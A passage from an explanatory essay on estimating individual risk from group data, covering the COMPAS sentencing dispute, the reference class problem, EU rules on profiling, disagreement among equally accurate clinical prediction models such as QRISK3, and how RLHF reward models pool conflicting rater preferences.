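Their illustration was a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns over a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the player can be confident of winning between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single deal, they put the interval at 12% to 99%. They were right that nobody can be sure of winning one deal, but the interval they gave for it is flawed.

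Both the group and the individual ranges come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of the sample who reoffended, n is the number of people in the sample, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Setting p to 0.35 and n to 116 gives the range of 27% to 44%. To get the individual range, Hart and his co-authors kept p at 0.35 and set n to 1.

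But one person either reoffends or doesn't, so in a sample of one, p can only be 0 or 1, not 0.35. Imrey and Dawid add that the formula isn't reliable for such a small sample. If the true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval from one observation contains it only 80% of the time. The width of the 3% to 91% range also doesn't depend on how much evidence there is. It would be just as wide if the 35% came from a million offenders, because n would still be 1.

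It is also unclear what the individual range of 3% to 91% is supposed to contain. The only candidate is a personal risk that may differ from that of other people in the category, because the person's outcome is either 0 or 1, both outside the range, and the group's rate already has a much narrower range. But the data contain no information about how much personal risks differ within a category.

The same ambiguity arose with the 20 patients in 100 who fell ill. Imrey and Dawid compare a population in which everyone has a 60% risk of reoffending with one in which 60% are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If we pick two people at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does.

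Repeated outcomes for each person would show whether people with the same score have different risks. Doctors can estimate one patient's risk of migraine by counting migraines over many weeks, but a court can't release the same offender repeatedly to measure how often they reoffend. Without further assumptions, we therefore can't calculate a margin of error around one person's risk of reoffending, or say that it is very wide. Hart and his co-authors were right to suspect that people with the same score differ in risk. The data don't rule this out, but they can't show how large the differences are.

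### A reasonable price for an uncertain event

A group rate can be useful without such a margin. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, makes this point with two sisters who inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether the next penny from a jar will come from the Denver mint. A ticket pays a dollar if it does. After 111 draws from the fourth jar produce 19 Denver pennies, one sister considers 17 cents a fair price for a ticket. The counts match the violence data, where 19 of 111 people in the fourth category reoffended.

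Wilson's formula with n set to 1 would give a range of about 1% to 86% for the next penny. A sister who took this to mean that she knew almost nothing might sell tickets for 5 cents or buy them for 60, and would lose money over time either way. She knows enough to set a price even though she can't predict the next penny. Mossman argues that the purpose of a risk assessment is similarly to help someone decide what to do when the outcome is uncertain, and that a good probability is enough for that.

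Imrey and Dawid call a group's rate applied to one of its members an individualised risk, to distinguish it from a truly individual one. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) explains when using it is justified. If a forecaster knows only which of the nine categories each offender is in, everyone in a category should get the same forecast, and the forecasts will be calibrated only if they match each category's actual rate. For that forecaster, the group's rate is the right probability for each member.

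In the penny story, the sisters' brother draws each penny blindly from a known jar. A judge, however, has met the defendant and knows many things about him, each of which places him in a different group.

### One defendant, two groups

A hypothetical defendant is 52 and has seven convictions. In the state's records, 60% of people with five or more convictions were rearrested within two years of release, but only 20% of people over 50 were. Both rates may be accurate, yet a judge who used the first would estimate his risk of rearrest to be three times as high as a judge who used the second would.

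This is the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, quoted in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, proposed using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. For our defendant, that means people over 50 with at least five convictions. We can't work out their rate from the rates for the two broader classes, just as Robinson's row and column totals didn't determine the counts in his tables.

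Suppose the records contain only 12 such people, and police rearrested five of them. The rate is 42%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 68%, which is wider than the gap between the two rates we started with. Adding that the defendant has a job, has stopped drinking and lives with his sister would make the group more like him but shrink it further. With enough details, he would be the only person in the group, and we don't yet know whether he will be rearrested.

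Dawid sees no reason to assume that the rate settles as the group becomes more specific, and little evidence that it does. A statistical model can give an estimate for every combination of traits, even those that few or no people share, by assuming a pattern, for instance that age lowers the odds of rearrest by the same proportion whatever a person's record. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the assumption holds.

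Loomis faced this problem and couldn't see which choices Northpointe had made. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't know how COMPAS compared Loomis with its reference population, or even whether that population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The dispute over gender was also partly about the choice of group. According to the state, the corrections department compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Men reoffend more often than women on average, and the justices reasoned that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both.

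Dawid doesn't think there is a true individual risk for a forecaster to discover. To assess Cain, an imaginary prisoner seeking parole, he would consider everything he knew about Cain and other people, then settle on the odds at which he would bet that Cain will turn violent. Others could then judge his forecasts by their record over many prisoners. Using more detail could make the forecasts more informative but also harder to get right. Dawid therefore thinks courts might sensibly restrict themselves to a few simple characteristics, perhaps listed in a statute.

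### Judges generalise too

The alternative to a risk score is usually a judge's own estimate, which also depends on groups. Loomis's judge cited his history on supervision. That history is evidence about the future only because people who have failed on supervision tend to fail again. A judge who says that a defendant seems remorseful or has a supportive family is making the same kind of inference, but from a reference group held only in the judge's memory, where nobody else can inspect it.

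Statistical rules often predict better than such judgements. Imrey and Dawid cite half a century of research, beginning with the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which statistical predictions usually matched or outperformed those of experts. They suggest that people tend to read too much of a story into the facts in front of them. We also tend to hear more about cases in which an expert rightly overruled the statistics than about cases in which the expert was wrong.

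Most of that research comes from other fields. Imrey and Dawid report that a 2012 review of tools for assessing the risk of violence found mixed results, and that a later analysis found signs of bias in studies by the tools' own developers. They regard how the tools compare with clinicians as an empirical question that no argument about groups and individuals can settle.

Evidence from courts is also hard to interpret. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk tools for pretrial release decisions. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell sharply after the state adopted one in 2017, but they warn that the tools' effect is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. They also warn that judges who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it, so a more accurate prediction doesn't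 necessarily lead to a better decision.

The comparative defence is also a better argument for statistical prediction in general than for COMPAS. In a separate opinion, Justice Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did. If that finding holds up, a court could get the same accuracy from a short public formula that defendants could check and challenge.

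### Inaccurate, incomplete or unjust

Critics of risk scores often conflate three complaints that need different remedies: the score is inaccurate, it ignores known facts about the person, and punishing people based on statistics is unjust even when the statistics are right.

The most familiar complaint about COMPAS is that its scores are inaccurate. The answers about a defendant's past may be wrong, or the reference group may come from another state or decade. California's 2010 validation study found that COMPAS's general scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard for such tools, but its violence scale fell short. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A score can be calibrated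 for both groups and still produce such a gap if the groups' rearrest rates differ. Local testing, corrected records and better data can reduce inaccuracy, but they can't determine which kind of error matters most.

A score may be accurate for a group but omit a decisive fact about an individual. If a defendant has become paralysed since his last assault, the reoffending rate for people with his record is a poor guide to his risk of committing another. A larger sample won't help unless it records paralysis. Someone has to consider the individual defendant and be free to depart from the score.

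Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that people have a right to this kind of attention. Every rule learned from data fails for some people, and adding one person to the training data can change the rule and therefore which people it fails. When the risk of harm is high, a decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits the person at hand. They propose weighing how far the decision takes the individual into account, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do.

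The hardest question is who has to show that the rule doesn't fit. Dawid would let people appeal on the ground that a score had left out relevant facts, but would expect them to make a good case. Cen and Raghavan do not require people to prove that the rule made a mistake about them. Their approach suits sentencing better in one respect, because a defendant can't prove in advance that he won't reoffend and, if he is imprisoned, may never find out whether he would have. But if judges make exceptions on weak grounds, decisions may become less accurate overall, and people who are good at telling their story may benefit while those who aren't lose out.

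A score could still be called unjust even if it were accurate and included every relevant fact. On one common view, punishment should depend on what people have done, and giving someone two extra years because similar people reoffend is wrong however reliable the prediction. Loomis made a related argument about gender. He cited *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The US Supreme Court struck down the law even though the state had statistics to justify the difference. But Loomis hadn't brought an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin justices didn't have to decide whether the same principle applied to COMPAS.

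This objection is weaker against other uses of a score, such as choosing a treatment programme. It also applies to a judge who adds two years on a hunch about the defendant's future, so replacing COMPAS with the judge's intuition would not answer it.

### The law on profiling

The European Union's AI Act has since banned AI systems that estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime, if the estimate is based "solely" on profiling or on an assessment of the person's character (Article 5(1)(d), quoted in Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The law firm Wiggin gives an example from the Commission's guidelines, a police system that predicts criminal behaviour only from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

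The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not prohibit crime prediction outright. A European court using a tool like COMPAS would probably argue that the tool draws largely on a person's actual criminal record and that a judge weighs its score with other evidence. The Commission's guidelines would not settle the matter because they are not binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions.

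The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a broader rule on automated decisions, although it doesn't govern criminal sentencing. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, including profiling. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency cited trade secrecy, as Northpointe had. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

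That test depends on how much the score influences the outcome, even when a human formally decides. A lender that rejects almost everyone with a low score would meet it, but a lender that used the score only to confirm a conclusion it had reached on other grounds, as Loomis's judge claimed to have done, probably would not.

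## Clinical risk models: equal accuracy, different risks for the same patient

Northpointe and SCHUFA kept their methods secret, so nobody could check how another equally accurate model would have scored Loomis or the loan applicant. Medical researchers can make that comparison because they can build many models from the same patient records.

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age and test results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some outcome later. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest that a doctor might explain a 30% risk of dying within five years by saying that, among 100 people with the patient's characteristics, the model predicts that 30 will die in that time and 70 will live. The model's developers choose which characteristics define that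 group.

### Two models that tie

Suppose 1,000 people have these rates of heart attack over ten years.

| | A parent had a heart attack | Neither parent did |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 95 of 250 (38%) | 30 of 250 (12%) |
| Normal blood pressure | 30 of 250 (12%) | 10 of 250 (4%) |

One model uses only blood pressure. It predicts a 25% risk of heart attack for the 500 people with high blood pressure, 125 of whom have one, and an 8% risk for the other 500, 40 of whom have one. A second model uses only family history, and predicts 25% for people with an affected parent and 8% for everyone else. Both models are perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.65.

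A woman with high blood pressure and healthy parents has a 25% risk under the first model and an 8% risk under the second. If her doctor prescribes a drug at 10% or above, she gets it only under the first model. The choice of model changes the prescription for half the people in the table, and comparing the models' overall calibration or discrimination cannot settle which one to use. A model that included both her blood pressure and her parents' health would put her risk at 12%, but adding a third fact, such as smoking, could change it again. Loomis's judge faced the same reference class problem.

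Models that use the same facts and perform equally well overall can also disagree about a patient with an unusual combination of traits, because they make different assumptions about such combinations. For example, logistic regression usually assumes that each trait changes the odds of disease by a fixed proportion, while a random forest doesn't.

### Five models for a suspected blood clot

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on 6,087 patients with symptoms of deep vein thrombosis, a clot in the leg that can kill if it travels to the lungs. Ultrasound confirmed a clot in 19% of them. Every model used the same six facts: age, sex, D-dimer blood test result, any previous clot, active cancer, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. The models had similar AUCs, between 0.81 and 0.84.

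The researchers used a threshold of only 2% because a missed clot is dangerous. One patient's estimated risk was 0% from the random forest, 1.1% from ordinary logistic regression, 1.2% from a neural network, 2.8% from ridge regression (which pulls its estimates towards the average) and 10% from a support vector machine. Ordinary regression put another patient's risk at 36% and the random forest put it at 3%, both above the threshold.

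These gaps are less alarming than they look. The forest and the support vector machine were badly calibrated, so a routine check would have ruled them out. Ridge regression and the support vector machine also estimated a risk above 2% for all 6,087 patients, so neither could have cleared anyone. Ordinary regression and the neural network, the two models the researchers considered well calibrated, almost agreed on the risk for both patients.

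The study reports that these two models classified many other patients differently, with ordinary regression identifying 98% of clots at the 2% threshold and the network only 82%. But about 5% of the patients the network placed below 2% had a clot, which shouldn't happen if its low estimates are well calibrated. Sound models built from thousands of patients and only six facts, five of them yes-or-no, should give similar estimates.

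### The same 100 patients, 59,400 times

A larger experiment separates the reasons for disagreement. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps doctors decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist cancer surgeon. They set aside 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and calculated each one's risk with thousands of models. The models differed in ways that correspond to three kinds of uncertainty:

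- Estimation uncertainty comes from having a limited sample. Another 400 patients from the same hospital would produce a slightly different model.
- Model uncertainty comes from the developers' choices, such as whether to use regression or a random forest, or whether to split patients into two age groups.
- Applicability uncertainty concerns whether the model suits the patient's setting. Another hospital may measure tumours differently or see a different mix of patients.

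The researchers combined 33 ways of building a model, six ways of defining tumour size and handling missing data, and three sources of training data (hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö), which gave 594 combinations. They used each combination to train models on 100 random samples, for a total of 59,400 models, then repeated the process with larger samples. To have enough patients, they generated synthetic records that mimicked the real ones.

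The table shows how much the estimates for the same patient varied. Each figure is the width, in percentage points, of the middle 95% of a patient's estimates, averaged over the 100 patients. The figures for samples, measurements and hospitals come from logistic regression.

| What varied | Trained on 400 patients | Trained on 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of patients | 22 | 4 |
| Way of building the model | 22 | 18 |
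| Measurements and missing data | 11 | 9 |
| Hospital that supplied the data | 15 | 11 |
| All of these | 46 | 39 |

Only estimation uncertainty shrinks much with more data. It falls roughly with the square root of the sample size, so 25 times as many patients make the range about five times narrower. More data bring each method closer to its best answer, but that answer can differ between methods. If one model treats everyone over 50 alike and another lets risk rise with each year of age, they will still give a 51-year-old different risks after being fitted to a million patients. The extra data can show which model fits better, but only if developers compare them.

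Collecting more records from Leuven also provides no information about patients in Rome, where half of the tumours were malignant, compared with 37% in Leuven. Reducing applicability uncertainty requires studies at several hospitals, standardized measurements, and checks on local patients. Barreñada and colleagues warn that a huge dataset of poor-quality records can even make matters worse.

The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, so it did not reflect the disagreement between models. Among models trained on 10,000 patients, about 1% disagreed with the majority about which side of the 10% referral threshold a typical patient fell on when only the sample varied, compared with 11% when everything varied.

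A careful hospital would face less disagreement than this, because it would reject some of the models. At the largest sample size, individual AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models were useless for deciding on surgery. One way of filling in missing blood tests used the patient's diagnosis, which no doctor would have in advance. A model from Rome would also need recalibrating before use in Leuven. But disagreement could also be greater, because the researchers never varied the six predictors, and changing a predictor moved the woman's risk in the invented example from 8% to 25%.

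Models can also disagree about a patient's risk because of a choice that looks purely technical, the performance measure used to select their settings. Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026), in *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, built 180 models from Dutch general practice records to predict dementia, lung cancer and colorectal cancer. For each disease and algorithm, they varied only this measure. Models with similar AUCs estimated one patient's risk of colorectal cancer at anywhere from 1.5% to 51%.

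Vereijken and colleagues also write that about 13,000 of the 43,342 patients in their lung cancer test would be classified differently. That figure corresponds to 70% agreement between two models, and most of the models they compared agreed more often than that.

### A range around one person's risk

Most models report a single number. Riley and colleagues want developers to calculate how much it might have changed with a different sample, and they recommend a method called bootstrapping because it works for almost any kind of model. Suppose a developer built a model from 500 patients. The procedure is:

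1. Draw 500 patients at random from those records, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Build the model again from this new set, repeating every step, including any selection of predictors.
3. Use the new model to calculate the risk of the patient in question.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

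Riley and colleagues calculated bootstrap ranges for individual patients' predicted risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. With a model built from 500 patients, one person's predicted risk was 24%, with a range from about 8% to 58%. The ranges were far narrower with a model built from 40,830 patients. A bootstrap range depends on the amount of evidence, unlike the range that Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated for one offender.

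Some tools already display such ranges. CRASH, an online calculator for patients with brain injuries, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 48% to 69%. Many models were built on too little data to give a range this narrow. In *Harnessing uncertainty in clinical prediction models using Stata*, Ensor cites a review in which 73% of published models used inadequate samples.

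Someone testing an existing model often can't rebuild it, but can compare its predictions with outcomes in new patients. In one such test of a breast cancer model, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual recurrence rate between 78% and 100%. This range applies to everyone with the same predicted risk, however different they are in other ways. The test can also show that a model is faulty. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the range was about 25% to 45%, entirely above the prediction.

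A bootstrap range leaves out most model uncertainty and all applicability uncertainty, because every repetition uses the same modeling procedure and the same source of patients. In the ovarian study, a doctor with a model trained on 10,000 patients might have seen a range of 4 points, even though other reasonable choices in building the model could have moved the estimate much further. A narrow range is reassuring only with separate evidence that the model suits the patient.

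### How many patients like this one?

A range of probabilities can be hard to explain. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, convert it into a number of people. If a doctor could observe N patients exactly like this one, each with risk p, the share who had the outcome would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting that equal to V, the variance of the patient's predicted risk across the bootstrap models, and solving for N gives the effective sample size:

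N = p(1 − p) / V

For example, if the predicted risk is 20% and the bootstrap predictions have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, N is 0.16/0.0016, or 100. The prediction is then as stable as a rate observed in 100 similar patients.

Thomassen and colleagues trained five models on 23,034 American heart attack patients and tested them on patients from other countries. All five models had AUCs of 0.82 or 0.83, but the effective sample sizes differed widely. The elastic net in the table is a form of regression that limits the influence of each predictor, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees.

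| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest for any patient |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 |

Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that a prediction is "effectively based on X people" with similar traits. They imagine a patient replying, "but were any of them women?", which could start a useful conversation about who was in the data. Calculating this number for each patient also shows where a model is weak. Even for logistic regression, where the median was above 2,500, one prediction was effectively based on only 12 patients.

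A high effective sample size doesn't make a prediction accurate, because the calculation assumes that the model is correct. Logistic regression has high effective sample sizes because its simple assumptions let very different patients contribute to each estimate. A model that gave everyone the average risk would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for every patient, but it couldn't distinguish between them. The measure is therefore better for finding patients whose predictions are uncertain than for choosing between models.

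### Whether the single number is enough

Some researchers think that doctors should ignore these ranges. Suppose a drug is worth taking when a patient's risk is above 10%, and a patient's risk is equally likely to be 6% or 18%. The average is 12%, and about 12 in 100 such patients will fall ill, so treating them all does as much good as if each had a risk of exactly 12%. Saying that 12 in 100 will fall ill already conveys uncertainty, and adding a range may only confuse or frighten people.

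Barreñada and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that a hospital is justified in using a model that improves outcomes across its patients, even if an equally useful model would have led to different treatment for some of them.

But the argument assumes that the doctor must decide now, without learning anything more. If a scan could show whether the patient's risk is 6% or 18%, it might be worth doing, because the result would change the treatment. If the doctor already knew the risk was 12%, the scan would add no information. Riley and colleagues make a similar point about a man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with a range up to 10%. If he were 85 and in poor health, he might decline more tests, whereas a healthy 40-year-old might want them.

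Accounting for uncertainty can also change the single risk estimate. In another of their examples, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models is 4.7%, which would mean no biopsy. He has little to lose either way, because his risk is so close to his threshold.

A more serious problem is that calibration doesn't determine which prediction to use. Both models in the invented example were perfectly calibrated, yet among the 250 people with high blood pressure and healthy parents, one model predicted that 25% would have a heart attack and the other predicted 8%. The actual figure was 12%. A developer with enough records can find such errors by checking outcomes among the patients on whom two models disagree, then correct whichever model is wrong. Vereijken and colleagues cite a recent algorithm that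 uses disagreements this way.

Patients and relatives whom Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain a prediction was. A consultant had told one relative that a family member with a rare bone cancer had a 70% chance of survival, and the relative later wondered how reliable that figure could have been. A range might have led them to choose a different treatment. But Riley and colleagues don't recommend giving every patient a range by default, since some don't want one and it can cause anxiety.

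### The practice and the postcode

British general practitioners (GPs) use a model called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years, and official guidance advises offering cholesterol-lowering statins when that risk is above 10%. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built the model from the records of 7.89 million patients (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, 2017). Estimation uncertainty should therefore be small for most people, but the other two kinds of uncertainty remain.

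Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019), in *Do population-level risk prediction models … reliably predict individual risks?*, tested QRISK3 on 3.6 million patients from 392 practices. They compared it with a version that adjusted each patient's risk for their practice. The two versions ranked patients almost equally well, scoring 0.850 and 0.852 on a measure similar to the AUC. But among patients with a QRISK3 score of 10%, the adjusted risk ranged from 7.2% to 13.7%. The adjustment moved 24% of patients with QRISK3 scores between 10.5% and 11.5% below the statin threshold.

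Chance explains little of this. When Li and colleagues simulated practices that did not differ, the spread of the practice effects was about a seventeenth of what they had found. It is less clear that the adjusted risk is better for a given patient. Practices vary in how healthy their patients are and in how thoroughly they keep records. If one practice records more of its patients' diagnoses, those patients will look sicker even if they aren't.

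QRISK3 includes one measure of a patient's surroundings, a deprivation score for the area around their postcode, which reflects local rates of things such as unemployment, car ownership and home ownership. Susan Watt describes in the statistics magazine Significance a 67-year-old woman in west London who had normal cholesterol but was prescribed statins by her practice because her QRISK3 score was 12.1%. She could have scored below 10% with the same medical details and a different postcode. Her area counted as deprived, perhaps because many Londoners rent their homes and don't own cars, which isn't always a sign of poverty.

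Watt calls this an ecological fallacy. Strictly, QRISK3 isn't an example of Robinson's error, because its developers linked each area's score to individual patients' outcomes, not to the area's average rate of disease. The estimate can be right on average for people in such areas, but it is a mistake to treat the area's score as a fact about this woman's own circumstances. The model itself may also be flawed if renting and not owning a car predict heart disease less well in London than elsewhere. Researchers could test that by checking QRISK3's calibration among Londoners.

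A model that left out the postcode would make a different error. It would tend to underestimate risk for people in deprived areas, who have more heart disease and die earlier, and leave some of them untreated. Kimenai and Shah (2024), in *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores*, call including deprivation "a must but a challenge". An area can also affect health directly, which its residents' own incomes don't capture. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health* notes that data on individuals are more specific but harder to collect, and that people may not answer sensitive questions truthfully.

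A GP could run the calculator again with an average postcode to see how much of the 12.1% came from the area. If the score is over the threshold only because of the area, the GP could ask about the patient's own circumstances before recommending a drug she might take for years.

### Training for the average patient

The postcode gives a patient her neighbours' average. Training can also make a model fit typical patients better and unusual ones worse, because it usually minimises the model's average error over all the training patients. Suppose 50 patients in 10,000 have a rare form of a disease. A change that reduces the error by 1 unit for each of the other 9,950 patients and increases it by 150 units for each of the 50 still lowers the total error by 2,450 units. Training would favour that change even if the rare form were deadlier.

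*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) describes a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after she took a common antibiotic for acne. Her doctors suspected a very rare reaction to the drug. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert. Its developers had trained it largely on lung failure from infection and injury, and it relied on signs she didn't have, such as positive blood cultures.

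Azhir and colleagues overstate their case when they call this neglect an inevitable result of minimising average error. A flexible enough model with plenty of examples of the rare disease can learn to score those patients differently without becoming less accurate for the rest. Under the usual measures of error, its average error is then lowest when it gives every kind of patient the right risk. The neglect arises when the model is too simple to fit both groups, when there are too few rare cases to learn from, or when the data lack the information that distinguishes those cases. The paper also reports no experiment showing how much damage average-error training does in practice.

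One of its examples shows why the missing fact matters. A class of lung cancer drugs helped only about 10% of patients overall, but nearly 70% of those whose tumours had a mutation in a gene called EGFR. In Western countries, 10% to 15% of patients with the most common type of lung cancer have that mutation. Without the genetic test, a model could do no better than predict a low chance of response for almost everyone, however its developers weighted the errors.

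Where the data do distinguish the rare patients, Azhir and colleagues propose giving errors on those patients more weight in training, provided performance for common patients stays above a set minimum. They admit that choosing the weights is a political decision as well as a technical one, and want clinicians, patients, economists and ethicists to make it openly. They would keep the ordinary average for some purposes, such as routine screening.

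Extra weight can also distort the predicted risks. If a disease affects one patient in 200 and developers count each case ten times, a model calibrated to the reweighted data will predict an average risk of about 4.8% instead of 0.5%. That may be acceptable for an alarm that only prompts a closer look, but a doctor who quoted the number to a patient would overstate the risk almost tenfold. If a model already distinguishes patients with the rare disease from others but gives them a low probability of having it, a hospital can keep the calibrated risks and lower the threshold for raising the alarm.

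## Reward models trained on the pooled preferences of many people

When a medical model gives an unusual patient the wrong risk, the later outcomes of similar patients can reveal the mistake. A reward model often lacks this check because people can want different things from the same question. One user may want a blunt answer and another the caveats, and neither is wrong. Developers still usually train the reward model to give each response a single score, which shapes how the AI system treats all users.

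### From one rater's choice to everyone's system

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it works:

1. A rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one.
2. The developers record the prompt, the winning response and the losing one.
3. They fit a reward model that gives every response a score, so that winners tend to score higher than losers.
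4. They train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Step 2 discards the rater's identity. Some datasets keep an anonymous ID for each rater, but the standard reward model doesn't use it. It treats two opposite choices on the same pair the same way whether they come from two people who disagree or from one person who changed their mind.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

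P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. The Bradley-Terry loss for each recorded comparison is −log P(winner preferred to loser), which is close to zero when the winner has a much higher score and large when the loser does. Developers adjust the reward model to minimize the total loss. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula does not represent a 40% minority who consistently prefer B, and in effect treats their choices as random errors by people who share the majority's taste.

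Step 4 can turn a modest majority into nearly uniform behaviour. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β·r), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the language model initially gives A and B equally often, training with β at 1 makes it give A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. With β at 10, it gives A 98% of the time.

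### Which response gets the highest score

If there are only two responses, the one that most people prefer gets the higher score, but if there are three or more, the one that most people prefer may not score highest. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof allows raters to have different tastes, but it assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

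Suppose 60% of users rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda score, the average of its win rates, is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it scores 0.7. C scores 0.2. The reward model therefore ranks B highest, although 60% of users prefer A to B.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these users gives scores of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. Only the differences between scores matter, so setting A to 0 is arbitrary. The table compares the model's predictions with what the users prefer.

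| Comparison | Users who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about every pair, but its average predicted win rate for each response is exactly right. For A, 42% and 78% average to 60%. Minimising the loss makes the predicted and actual averages match, because if A won more often overall than the model predicted, raising A's score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score.

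B is a defensible winner because it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of users. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours responses many people find acceptable, and that critics have long complained that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

The influence of C is harder to defend. If the developers leave C out, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, although no user has changed their mind about A or B and nobody ranked C first. A also wins, by 0.54 to 0.52, if C stays and the developers add three paraphrases of A that users like exactly as much as the original. The responses usually come from a language model, so the phrasings it tends to produce can affect which answer wins. One proposed correction gives less weight to responses that have many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

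Many developers have several raters choose between the responses in each pair, then keep only the majority choice. A then wins because most raters prefer it to each of the other two responses, but the developers have discarded the votes against A from the 40% who rank it last before they fit the model.

Some populations have majority preferences that no set of scores can represent. Suppose a third of users rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. The majority preferences then form a cycle, because two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that making a reward model distinguish responses more finely can produce more of these cycles, even as the model captures more of what people care about. In their experiments with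 ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit. Their analysis also covers direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model but still pools everyone's choices.

Real reward models are less flexible than the theorem requires, because the same parameters determine all their scores, so changing one response's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple model of this kind can score one response above another that every rater preferred. An actual reward model can therefore do worse than Borda count, which describes the ideal fit.

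### How much a strong preference counts

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but a response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons with one that doesn't.

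No method could work out the average benefit from these comparisons alone, because they would look the same if low-income students gained only 1 point each. Mentioning the grant would then leave users 0.6 points worse off on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They also show that the reward model does rank responses by average benefit if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same pattern for every response. The grant breaks this condition because its value varies much more between users than that of most other advice.

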